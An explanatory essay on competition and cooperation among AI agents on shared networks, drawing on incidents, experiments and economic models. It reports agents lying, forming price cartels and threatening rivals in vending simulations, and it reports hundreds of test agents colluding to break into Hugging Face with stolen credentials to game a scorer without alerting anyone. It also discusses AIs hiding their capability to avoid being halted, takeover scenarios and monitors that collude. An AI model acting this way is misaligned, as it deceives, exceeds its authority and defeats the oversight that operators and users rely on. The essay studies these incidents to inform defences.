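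A longer and more elaborate test is Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from Andon Labs in which AI agents run competing vending machine businesses. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how Claude models in this simulation lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business skills and training to resist hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8.

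Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price-fixing cartels, though less than earlier models did. It also earned less than its predecessors. Andon Labs found no cases of the deception and power-seeking it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. So an agent can stop lying to its rivals and still fix prices with them, perhaps because the agents see a price agreement as ordinary cooperation.

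Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. It also planned to turn one competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, which would let it dictate that competitor's prices.

Claude Opus 5 later set a record in a Vending-Bench run, with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke cooperative agreements with rival agents during the run. If those agreements were about prices, the simulated customers may have gained from this. An operator who wants agents to keep their agreements with each other therefore needs to consider who those agreements could harm.

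### How 1,200 separate agents became a group

The largest known case of agents joining forces was in July 2026, when agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

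OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had its own task and was supposed to work in isolation. Many tasks were impossible because the agent had to use a particular program flaw that couldn't produce the required result. Some agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of others in a storage system they all used. One left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

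About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They shared tools, stolen credentials, research notes and results, including reports of what hadn't worked.

Unlike the agents in the server experiment, these agents had no reason to fight each other. One agent passing didn't make another less likely to pass, and an agent that shared a method could still use it. They also wanted the same information. Agents with impossible tasks needed to fool the scoring program, and a method that worked for one would probably work for all. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scoring program worked.

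The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and fail any agent that had got the answer in an unintended way. OpenAI used no such check, so a shortcut they found on the first night would have been enough for full marks. Much of the group's work together depended on this shared mistake, and nobody on the board corrected it.

### Leaders, rules and signatures

The group soon developed a division of labour. One agent with a large budget took over notes from the agent that had started the board and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments. The agents it chose often passed tasks on to others. Of 30 agents Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

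The agents also made rules for shared equipment. An agent could claim a task, veto a plan or ask the others to hold off. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and uploaded its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, and some arguments followed.

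Anyone could post under any name, which became a problem when one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, so that others could check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published keys for checking their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages. Signing gave an agent a lasting identity, which others need in order to trust its promises. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

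This suggests that agents can build some of the mechanisms of a coalition without outside help, even when their operator is trying to keep them apart. It is weaker evidence that they could hold a coalition of rivals together, because the veto rules worked among agents that mostly wanted the same thing, and ignoring a veto seems to have had few consequences.

### Why agents joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Agents could give more than one reason. Of the 100, 97 mentioned information about the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Most agents could therefore see a possible benefit to their own task, though it was often vague.

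Self-interest doesn't fully explain why the agents shared information. An agent that only wanted to pass could have read the board and posted nothing, since the others couldn't demand anything in return for what they knew. Wijk and colleagues saw little such free-riding. Agents shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and some used the end of their budgets to pass on what they had learned.

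The agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it anyway. One agent reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it", so they should continue. Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. The group could enforce a limit when a member objected, but members rarely objected. No agent tried to alert a person, and only three to six seem to have considered it.

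The investigators had only six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may make the agents look better coordinated, or better motivated, than they were. They also didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail.

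### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some agents went further and risked failing their own task to get information for the others. A few set up programs that would report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running, so these agents could never use the findings themselves. Others agreed to disable the program they were supposed to break into, to see whether it would come back in a form that was easier to break into. If it didn't, they would almost certainly fail.

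The coordinator assigned some agents to recruit volunteers for these experiments. The recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget and could be insistent. When one agent tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run, another told it that it had no chance of passing anyway, that the result could save "hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. The first agent then went ahead with the experiment.

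In another case, an agent with a very large remaining budget worried that it would forfeit its own chance. After others urged it on, it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed the scorer would fail it because it had already seen the answer illegitimately.

Such a sacrifice requires little concern for others if the agent is unlikely to pass anyway. Suppose an agent gives up a 2% chance of passing to run an experiment that raises the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. The group gains one expected pass and the agent loses 0.02 of one, so the experiment is worthwhile if the agent gives the others' success just 2% of the weight it gives its own. If its own chance were 50%, it would need to give them 50%. At least some of these agents helped others only when they had little to lose. The agent that first suggested reporting on the scorer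 removed its own program minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) returned to these cases in November and gave three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Developers train AI systems to be agreeable, so the agents may have given in to repeated requests. They have also learned from human writing that is full of solidarity and self-sacrifice. Or their training may have rewarded groups for reaching a shared objective, in which case losing one member can be worthwhile. Rubin stresses that these are hypotheses.

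*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* proposes a way to separate two of these ideas. If agents sacrifice themselves because training rewarded group success, they should do so more readily when they expect the group to gain more. If they are following instructions they find around them, the strength of the request should matter more than the benefit. The incident contains examples of both. Early volunteers chose to report on the scorer without being recruited and called it altruistic, while many later sacrifices followed assignments and explicit orders to go ahead. Researchers could test the two explanations by offering agents a very useful sacrifice that nobody asks for and a nearly useless one that others demand.

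### Shared goals, likeness or training to defer

About 95% of the agents in the incident ran on one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Running on the same model could have helped them cooperate, since copies tend to look for help in the same places and quickly understand each other's abbreviations. But a shared model can't be enough by itself, because copies of one model also fought over Anthropic's server and defected together in the company's prisoner's dilemma.

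The agents on the message board had compatible goals, unlike the agents fighting over the server. This is the more likely reason they behaved differently, though the models, tasks and means of communication also differed. But compatible goals may not be enough to prevent fighting, since the mathematics agents at Anthropic fought although their answers didn't conflict.

Training is the other possible explanation. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI was training a model in May 2026 to collaborate with other agents and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible. Anderson reports that OpenAI blames part of the incident on subagent training, in which a model learns to carry out work for an agent in charge. A model trained this way may treat a message from an unknown sender as an assignment. Wijk and colleagues heard a similar explanation from a researcher but didn't investigate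 it.

Models from outside OpenAI have done this too. Anderson describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, but this is a guess.

He points out that training against one problem can make another worse. Agents that defer to others are easy to recruit into a harmful group. Training agents to resist hostile ones may have contributed to the threats and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, and could make agents less willing to accept correction from people.

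Perrault and Wilder argue that the public evidence can't show whether the agents in the Hugging Face incident valued one another's success for its own sake. This matters for predicting what they would do elsewhere. An agent that cares about its copies should keep helping them when their interests conflict with its own, but one that helps them because they share its goals should stop when those goals diverge.

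They try to separate these motives in their own experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol was more generous when future partners would see its choices, which suggests that it was at least partly protecting its reputation. Another test lets a model give its partner tasks that the partner likes, which are less useful than credits for any later purpose. Sol gave up its own preferred tasks about half the time for a model described as its continuation, and less often for others.

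Sol usually refused to let another model be shut down in return for 100 extra credits, but it often accepted when that model was its own continuation. It seems to have cared about their combined credits, regardless of which one survived. Claude Fable 5.1 generally refused such offers, but it was more willing to accept when the other model was described as spending its spare credits on video games, which suggests that even a generous model may care what its partners want.

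Asking the models for their reasons would not have revealed all of this. Several changes in Sol's behaviour hardly appeared in the summaries of its reasoning, while GLM 5.3's full reasoning reflected most of its changes. Wijk and colleagues had access to full reasoning, which is better evidence of motives than summaries are, but an agent that calls its own act altruistic may still be acting for another reason.

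Agents' concern for their copies could also change which coalitions are stable. In the example with 3, 4 and 5 machines, all three agents survive because the agent with 4 can't trust the agent with 5. If those two are copies that value each other's success as much as their own, the stronger one gains nothing by eliminating the other. The pair is then stable without a binding promise, and distrust between them no longer protects the agent with 3 machines. On a network with models from several developers, the agents most at risk might be those with the fewest copies.

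## What decides whether many agents survive in the long run?

The number of copies of an agent can change quickly. Users start more copies of an agent that gets their work done and drop one that doesn't, so a type of agent can disappear from a network even if no rival attacks it. Whether several types last depends largely on whether a small lead tends to grow.

### When small advantages grow

Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) studies rivals that can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Each rival divides its effort between producing with the resources it holds and fighting to take or keep resources. Hirshleifer calls this situation anarchy and argues that it can be orderly but is fragile. It lasts only if each rival keeps enough income to live on and extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, so that small advantages don't decide fights.

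Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, gives the usual formula for the returns to fighting. If A puts in effort *a* and B puts in effort *b*, A's share of the prize is

aᵐ / (aᵐ + bᵐ)

The exponent m measures how decisive the fight is. In the table below, A starts with an effort of 60 and B with 40. The table assumes they fight over everything again each round, with efforts proportional to what they won in the round before.

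| Decisiveness (m) | A's share after one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 77% | 97% | over 99.9% |

When m is below 1, A's lead shrinks in every round. When m is 3, an agent that starts with 51% of the total effort holds 96% of the prize after four rounds.

The value of m can differ greatly between resources on the same network. Agents that flood a job queue probably win slots roughly in proportion to their requests, so m is near 1. If two agents have administrator rights and can lock each other out, the slightly faster one may take everything, so m is very high. Agents could therefore share a queue for months, and a single command could still start a winner-take-all fight over the machine that runs it.

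Hirshleifer's condition about income limits how many agents can coexist. Suppose n equal agents each have 100 units of effort, which they divide between work and fighting, and then fight over everything they produce. Solving Hausken's model for this case gives each agent an income of

100 / (1 + m(n − 1))

A new agent adds its work to the total, but every agent then spends more effort on fighting. If an agent needs an income of 10 to be worth running, the network can support 19 agents at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 1 and only 4 at m = 3.

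Conflict can even out incomes because the poorer side usually has reason to put more into fighting, according to a finding by Jack Hirshleifer quoted in *Jack Hirshleifer*, UCLA Economics' page of tributes to him. Hausken similarly notes that an agent that is bad at producing may spend a larger share of its resources on fighting, since it gives up less by doing so. An outdated agent that writes poor code but still has administrator rights may have the most to gain from taking what others make.

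Hirshleifer describes two ways for anarchy to break down. The first is amorphy, in which nobody holds on to resources. A later reprint, *Anarchy and its breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 2009), gives the example of fish in the open sea, which eat what they find and don't defend territories because their food won't stay in one place. A request limit that refills every minute is similar, because agents can't save unused requests. In the second, a more organised system such as a hierarchy takes over. Weaker agents may keep running in a hierarchy, but if they all end up working towards the leader's goal, the network no longer has several independent agents.

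### Losing without a fight

A type of agent can die out simply because a rival uses up what it needs. Ecologists study this with equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out separately in the 1920s. Suppose a network has enough work and computing power for 100 copies of type 1 alone or 80 copies of type 2 alone. Each copy of one type takes up half as much of the other type's room as one of that type's own copies would. If N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of copies, type 1 grows as long as

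N₁ + 0.5N₂ < 100

and type 2 grows as long as

N₂ + 0.5N₁ < 80

The numbers settle at 80 copies of type 1 and 40 of type 2.

Suppose the developer of type 1 trains it to do most of type 2's jobs, which raises type 1's effect on type 2 from 0.5 to 0.9. A full population of 100 type 1 copies then takes up the room of 90 type 2 copies, but the network has room for only 80. Type 2 dies out, even though type 1 hasn't stopped any programs or deleted any logins. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion.

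Two types coexist if each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's. At an effect of 0.5, one more copy of type 1 lowers type 1's growth rate by 1% of its maximum and type 2's by about 0.6%. At 0.9, it lowers type 2's by about 1.1%, so type 1 limits type 2 more than itself. An upgrade to type 1 could have the same result even if both types kept doing the same jobs. If type 1 became efficient enough for the network to support more than 160 copies of it, type 2 would die out even at an effect of 0.5.

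If each type limits the other's growth more than its own, the outcome depends on which has more copies at the start. Agents that shut down each other's programs could easily be in this position. The type that arrived first may then keep out a better one.

A separate niche protects an agent because its rivals' growth does it little harm. The niche could be a kind of work that the others do badly, a service they don't use or a time of day when they are idle. A different goal isn't a niche. Two agents with opposite goals that need the same processor time compete fully, while two copies with the same goal may hardly compete if one works at night. So different goals make agents more likely to fight, but they don't help several types to survive.

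The equations also leave out things that matter on a network. A company may replace every copy of one agent in an afternoon because it has signed a contract with another developer. Extinction is also rarely final, because anyone who still has the model can start it again.

### Could one agent come to dominate?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a single AI might come to dominate the world. The first project to build an AI far more capable than people could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take complete control. It could use that lead to create a "singleton", a world with one decision-maker at the top. Bostrom thinks this is more likely if the AI improves very fast. A rival six months behind has no time to catch up if the leader goes from human level to far beyond it in a week, but it may stay close if the same progress takes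 decades.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this into a simple formula. The first AI attacks as soon as it can, and a later one survives if it sets up a defence before that. One AI therefore ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the later AI is behind the first. The time that an AI takes to become powerful drops out, because the model assumes that it is the same for both. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the later AI is ready on day 18 and survives. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, it has no chance. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for some random variation around these figures, the chance that one AI ends up alone is about 0.3% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second.

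They also explain why attack may be quicker than defence when both sides have put little work into security. Suppose a server has 20 unknown flaws and each side finds one at random. There is only a 5% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. A defender that finds and fixes all 20 is safe from attacks of this kind, so the balance may shift towards defence as both sides do more of this work.

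In the model, an attack is permanent and the leader always wants to make one. Neither is always true on a shared network. A user can restore a deleted agent, and the leader may gain less from attacking than from sharing. Bostrom's argument is also about the whole world, and an agent that takes over one company's server gains very little power over agents elsewhere.

The spread of methods and models between developers could stop one agent from pulling ahead of all the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the gap between the leader and the runner-up to shrink as more developers work on advanced AI. Specialisation can also help other agents survive if the leader is not the best at everything, though a niche gives no protection from a leader that can attack at will. The others can form a coalition against the leader, provided they act before it is stronger than all of them together.

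They may not see that lead in time. In a model by Mohseni, people would halt an AI if they knew it was highly capable. If hiding its ability is easy and highly capable AIs aren't too common, every such AI hides it, including those whose goals people would approve of. An agent that expects its rivals to unite against the strongest agent has much the same reason to look weak.

*Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) summarises a similar debate about people that economists and philosophers had in the 1970s. Robert Nozick argued that if private firms competed to protect customers and enforce the law, one would eventually become dominant. Gordon Tullock thought the people best at using force would overpower the rest and impose a government. But Michael Taylor found that repeated dealings could sustain cooperation without a government, and David Friedman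 explained why rival police forces would have a reason to settle disputes by bargaining instead of violence. Powell and Stringham say that how much order and how much conflict there would be is an empirical question. Human history is an imperfect guide for AI agents because people, unlike AI agents, can't quickly make many copies of themselves.

### Merging into one agent

Several agents can also become one by agreement. Suppose A and B hand their machines, accounts and tasks to a single new agent whose goal is a weighted average of theirs. Both may gain, since neither has to guard its files or worry that the other will break a deal.

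The agents would have to bargain over the weights on their goals, and they may not want to keep those weights fixed. Andrew Critch showed in 2017 that if the two have different beliefs, an efficient merger shifts weight over time towards the one whose beliefs predict events better. Suppose A and B start with equal weights. A thinks there is an 80% chance that tomorrow's work will be mostly long computations, and B thinks the chance is 20%. The merged agent multiplies each side's weight by the probability that side gave to what happened. If the work is mostly long computations, the weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so A's goal now has 80% of the total weight and B's has 20%.

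Both can agree in advance to what is in effect a bet, because each expects to be right. A expects to end up with 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% of the weight on average, and so does B. If A wins five such bets in a row, its goal outweighs B's by about 1,000 to 1. A merger that started as a fair compromise can therefore end up serving one of the original goals almost exclusively, even if no one breaks the agreement.

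That makes a merger risky for an agent that is worse at forecasting and doesn't know it. Once it has handed over its machines, it also has nothing to fall back on if the new agent doesn't follow the agreed weights, and those weights would be very hard to check inside a neural network. On today's networks, the nearest equivalent is probably two users who agree to run one agent with joint instructions. Their merger is much safer than one between agents that have shut themselves down, because the users can separate if they don't like the results.

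### When the strong no longer need the weak

Weak agents might survive because strong ones need them. Mohseni examines this possibility for humans and AI, and finds that humans lose this protection once the AI can do without their help.

In the model, humans and an AI divide one stock of resources. The AI makes resources more productive for humans, so they need less to be as well off as they were before AI. If resources become four times as productive, humans need only 25% of what they had. An AI that cares nothing for humans will leave them more than 25% only if it would lose more than 25% of its output without their work. A deal can therefore benefit both sides if the AI would lose 40%, but no share satisfies both if it would lose only 15%.

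This condition doesn't include the AI's capability. A very capable AI that needs people to run its power stations has a reason to keep them well off, while a much less capable AI that needs nobody does not. Mohseni assumes that AI systems will need people less as they improve, but the model can't test this.

Humans also have leverage if they can make the AI lose enough output in a breakdown. The share of output it would lose without their work, plus the share they could destroy, must exceed 25%. If human work accounts for 15% of output, they need to be able to destroy more than 10%. But a fixed amount of damage matters less as the AI produces more. A loss of 12 units is 12% of an output of 100 but only 1.2% of an output of 1,000.

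Even when an AI needs human work, humans may not get much for it. If several identical groups of people can supply the same work, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Competition between AIs for human help tends to raise the human share, but that share can't exceed the value the help adds.

Mohseni points to similar cases in biology and farming. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, the parts of a cell that normally supply energy, after it acquired another way to do their essential work. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them.

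Most of this also applies to strong and weak agents, because the calculations don't depend on the weaker side being human. A weak agent may be in a worse position than a person because exact copies of it can do the same work, which makes each copy easy to replace unless they bargain together. However, the copies also make that type of agent hard to eliminate.

Mohseni's standard of success applies less well to agents. It compares how humans fare with how they fared before AI, but a weak agent may have no earlier period on the network to compare with. Its position can also improve if its user upgrades it. And if the strong agent takes over its work and does it well, the weak agent's user may be better off.

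### When the strong stop buying

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion about trade in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*. In their model, an agent can be a person, an AI system or a group of either. Agents buy services from one another, the total amount of money is fixed, and each agent always divides its spending among the same sellers in the same proportions.

An agent that buys from another risks not getting its money back. Suppose agents A and B have one dollar between them. A gets 1 unit of value for each dollar it spends on its own work and 1.5 for each dollar it spends with B, and B spends everything with A. If A also spends everything with B, each holds half the money on average, so A gets 0.75 per period. If A stops buying, it ends up with all the money and gets 1 per period. Buying is worthwhile for A only if it gets at least 2 units per dollar from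 B. Cai and colleagues show that two agents trade in equilibrium only if both can at least double the value of their money by buying from each other. Even then, not trading is also an equilibrium, because an agent that buys while the other doesn't runs out of money.

In a version with two strong and two weak agents, every buyer gets more for a dollar from either strong agent than from either weak one, so the strong agents stop buying from the weak ones. A weak agent that kept buying from the strong ones would run out of money, so the weak agents stop too. The two pairs end up with separate economies, and the weak agents get no benefit from the strong ones.

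The weak agents survive in this model partly because it has no land, energy or processor time that both groups need. If both groups had to share a limited amount of processor time, the strong agents would have a reason to take over the machines that the weak ones run on.

The result also depends on each agent's value for money staying fixed. Normally, a seller short of customers can cut its prices until it becomes good value. Economists have long argued that this lets a country trade even when others are better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it is relatively good at. This principle, called comparative advantage, would probably restore some trade between strong and weak agents. Mohseni replies that it guarantees only that the weaker side's work is worth something, which may be less than what that side needs. An agent whose work is worth less than the processor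 time it uses can't keep running by cutting its prices.

### When generous agents grow more slowly

Weak agents and people may still do well if strong agents care about them. Mohseni calculates how much weight an AI that needs nobody must give to human welfare, relative to its own goal, to leave humans as well off as they were before AI. In an example where humans need 25% of the resources, the weight must be more than 28% if the AI can produce 1 unit of its goal from all the resources, 80% if it can produce 10, and 98% if it can produce 100. These figures depend on the units used for the two payoffs, and they rise towards 100% only if the AI always has a use for more. An AI needs to care much less if its goal is limited, or if it makes human-held resources more productive as fast as it improves itself.

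Caring about people puts an agent at a disadvantage when agents compete. Suppose one variant of an AI leaves 10% of its resources to people and another leaves nothing, and each spreads in proportion to what it keeps. The selfish variant then grows from 1% of the population to half of it in about 44 rounds.

Penalties can prevent this. The generous variant is not outcompeted if selfish variants also expect to lose at least 10%. If monitors catch 40% of selfish variants and take half of what those have, the average loss is 20%, and the selfish variant dies out when it is rare. Mohseni counts any loss of this kind as a penalty, including when a developer retires the variant or customers leave it.

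Monitoring breaks down if the monitors come from the same population and selfish ones don't report each other. In the example, the average loss falls from 20% to 10% once half the population is selfish. The selfish variant dies out if its share is below half and takes over if its share is above half. An operator who checks only whether the system works today could miss how close it is to the tipping point.

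The same arithmetic applies to agents that show restraint towards other agents. An agent that keeps to its share of a request limit, or helps to maintain shared tools, may finish fewer jobs than one that doesn't. Users who compare only finished jobs will then start more copies of the less restrained agent. The earlier results on retaliation depend on the same agents meeting repeatedly. If users keep replacing agents, restraint also depends on users choosing to run agents that show it.

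That choice could also favour restraint. Mohseni assumes that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, as animals might. But people breed dogs for friendliness, and developers and users can likewise select agents that get on with others, provided they can tell which agents do and are willing to pay for them.

### Are many agents better for people?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that people are safer with many powerful AI systems than with one. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of having goals that fit human interests. If a single AI dominates, there is a 90% chance that its goals don't fit those interests. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would have goals that do. Even if most didn't, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

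If each of ten AIs has an independent 10% chance of being friendly, there is a 65% chance that at least one is friendly but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance that most are. Ten AIs are therefore much safer than one if a friendly minority can block the others or bargain on people's behalf, but they offer little protection if the majority can shut that minority out. The chances may not be independent, because developers use similar data and training methods. If all ten would turn out the same way, the chance that none is friendly is still 90%, the same as with one AI.

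According to Mohseni's results, when several AIs care about people, each benefits from what the others give to people, so those that care less can leave the giving to the one that cares most. If the givers also grow more slowly, one friendly AI among many may not be able to protect people for long.

Many AIs could also harm people by fighting each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humans might become "civilian" casualties of a long war between AI systems, and they accept that if such wars are likely enough, gambling on one AI could be safer. One dominant AI would have no rival to fight, but people would have no other AI to turn to if its goals were wrong. If it were a tool that did what its owners wanted, everyone else would depend on how those owners treated them.

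On an ordinary shared network, people have less to lose and can usually reverse a bad result. Customers may gain from several agents that compete for their work, unless those agents form a cartel. A hospital that just needs its booking system to stay up might reasonably prefer to run one agent and pay a higher price.

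## What can the people who run a network change?

The people who run a network can change how much an agent gains when a rival disappears, how likely an attack is to work, how often attackers are penalized, and how easily agents mistake an accident for an attack. They usually can't change what each agent wants, because agents' goals come from their users and their training.

People have managed shared resources in similar ways for centuries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users ran, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed what the long-lasting ones had in common. They had clear limits on who could use the resource, and rules that suited local conditions and that most users could help change. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and people could settle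 disputes quickly and cheaply. Outside authorities let the users organise themselves, and large systems contained smaller ones with their own rules.

Most proposals for AI agents resemble something on this list. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) mentions Ostrom's principles as one possible basis for local currencies that agents could trade in. But unlike AI agents, the villagers Ostrom studied couldn't make dozens of copies of themselves overnight or return under a new identity. Their communities also worried mainly about over-use, while an agent may be able to delete its rival's login. Her findings are therefore a better guide to quotas and disputes than to identity and access rights.

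### Leaving less to win

In the earlier example, two agents on one server each finish 6 jobs an hour by sharing, and either would finish 10 alone. Even a very patient agent therefore gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If the operator caps each agent at 7 jobs an hour, whether or not the other is running, that threshold rises to about 86%. With a cap of 6, an agent gains nothing by attacking even if it is sure to win.

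A cap on each agent's usage wastes capacity when one agent is idle. The operator could lend the unused share to the other agent, but that would give the other agent a reason to silence its rival. To reduce that incentive, the operator could lend out a share only when the agent that owns it reports being idle. If an agent stops responding without such a report, the operator could freeze its share until someone finds out why.

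Caps also limit ordinary overuse. Lee and colleagues suggest them, along with priority queues, for platforms where the agents of well-resourced users take all the appointment slots or chances to bid. But a cap on each account does little if an agent can open many accounts.

Separate workspaces reduce accidental interference between agents. Programmers can give each agent its own working copy of a codebase and combine the copies later, or assign each agent different files. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) calls these methods workarounds and predicts that agents will have the same problem in spreadsheets and design files. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, newer models that mostly kept to their own files got most of their changes into the game. But separate copies only postpone a conflict if someone must later choose between them. In the server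 experiment, the three agents each had their own machine but still fought over a fourth.

Tomašev and colleagues propose an auction for resources that many agents want, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of fair distribution. Each user's agent gets the same budget in a virtual currency and bids for computing power, data or priority in a queue. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if no user would rather have another's purchases and leftover money. This is only a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better with the same budget. People without an agent would get nothing unless someone provided for them separately.

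### Making attacks fail

Agents in the server experiment could lock each other out only because they had administrator rights. An operator could instead let agents submit new versions of a program and install them with a script that only the operator controls. Anthropic doesn't report running the experiment without administrator rights, so it's unclear how much the agents would still have fought.

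On many systems, a program's owner can stop it without administrator rights, so agents that share an account can stop each other's programs. Each agent therefore needs its own account. Agents may still get around account limits, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, where they shared stolen credentials.

Permissions work poorly if a failed attempt has no consequences, because an attack that will probably fail can still be worth trying. If an agent tries to delete another agent's login and is refused, the system should also alert the operator, who could suspend the first agent's access until a person has reviewed the case.

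Backups make a successful attack less valuable because the victim can be restored. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose "rollbacks", tools for voiding or undoing an agent's actions. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and researchers have built a system that can return an agent's work to an earlier saved state. A shared method for undoing agents' actions across companies is still only a proposal, but a single operator can benefit from rollbacks even if nobody else uses them.

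A rollback can't undo some kinds of harm, such as physical damage by a robot. Restoring a shared server to its state at noon may also erase what every other agent did that afternoon. And users have less reason to supervise their agents if they know that someone will undo the harm. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, so that users pay a premium or part of the cost.

### Knowing whom to punish

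Retaliation and fines work only if others can tell who did the damage. Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an agent an ID, which could also link that copy to any helpers it starts. A further step, which they call identity binding, would tie the copy to a person or company, as a number plate ties a car to its owner. The name of that person or company wouldn't have to be public.

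In the request-limit game, if IDs raise the hourly chance of tracing a flood from 10% to 90%, the lowest δ at which an agent refrains from flooding falls from 0.91 to 0.53.

A penalty's effect depends on whether it falls on the agent or its user. An agent with an hour of work left loses little when an operator bans it, and its user can start another copy. The user has more to lose, but fining the user deters the agent directly only if the agent cares about its user's costs. Otherwise the fine works more slowly, by giving users a reason to choose better-behaved agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a 2026 memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, proposes incentives of this kind, including liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards. It also calls for standard agent IDs, continuous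 monitoring and incident reports.

Reputation lets agents punish a defector they have never met. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a marketplace digitally sign a statement that a seller has completed a deal, so that later buyers can check the signature. The seller can't forge its record, but the record is only as reliable as the marketplace. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One analysis found that the sites TRUSTe certified were less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

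Fake identities are another weakness. According to Chan and colleagues, one person defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from many fake accounts. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human, such as an iris scan or confirmation from people already verified. That would stop one person from claiming ten people's shares, but would require sensitive data. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use agent IDs to pick targets, and that less anonymity could put people in danger or discourage whistleblowers.

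Evidence on which of these measures work comes mostly from simple games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. All the models consistently defected in one-off games. The researchers then tried repeated play, visible records of past behaviour, binding contracts and a trusted mediator. Contracts and mediation worked best. Cooperation that depended on repeated play fell sharply when partners changed, as they would on a network where users keep starting new agents.

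These measures became more effective in a simulated population where successful models spread. This is encouraging because an operator can use them without relying on every developer to train kind agents. But an agent's identity is harder to verify on a real network than in a game.

### Preventing false alarms

Agents that don't know about each other can easily mistake accidental interference for an attack. Suppose 5 in every 100 agents are hostile and always interfere with their neighbours. If an agent thinks each of the other 95 has a 5% chance of interfering by accident, then after one disruption it should put the chance that its neighbour is hostile at 51%. If it knows that the machine is crowded and the chance of an accident is 20%, it should put that chance at only 21%. In the earlier table on first strikes, agents attack if they think the chance of being attacked is above 25%, so knowing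 that the machine is crowded could prevent a fight.

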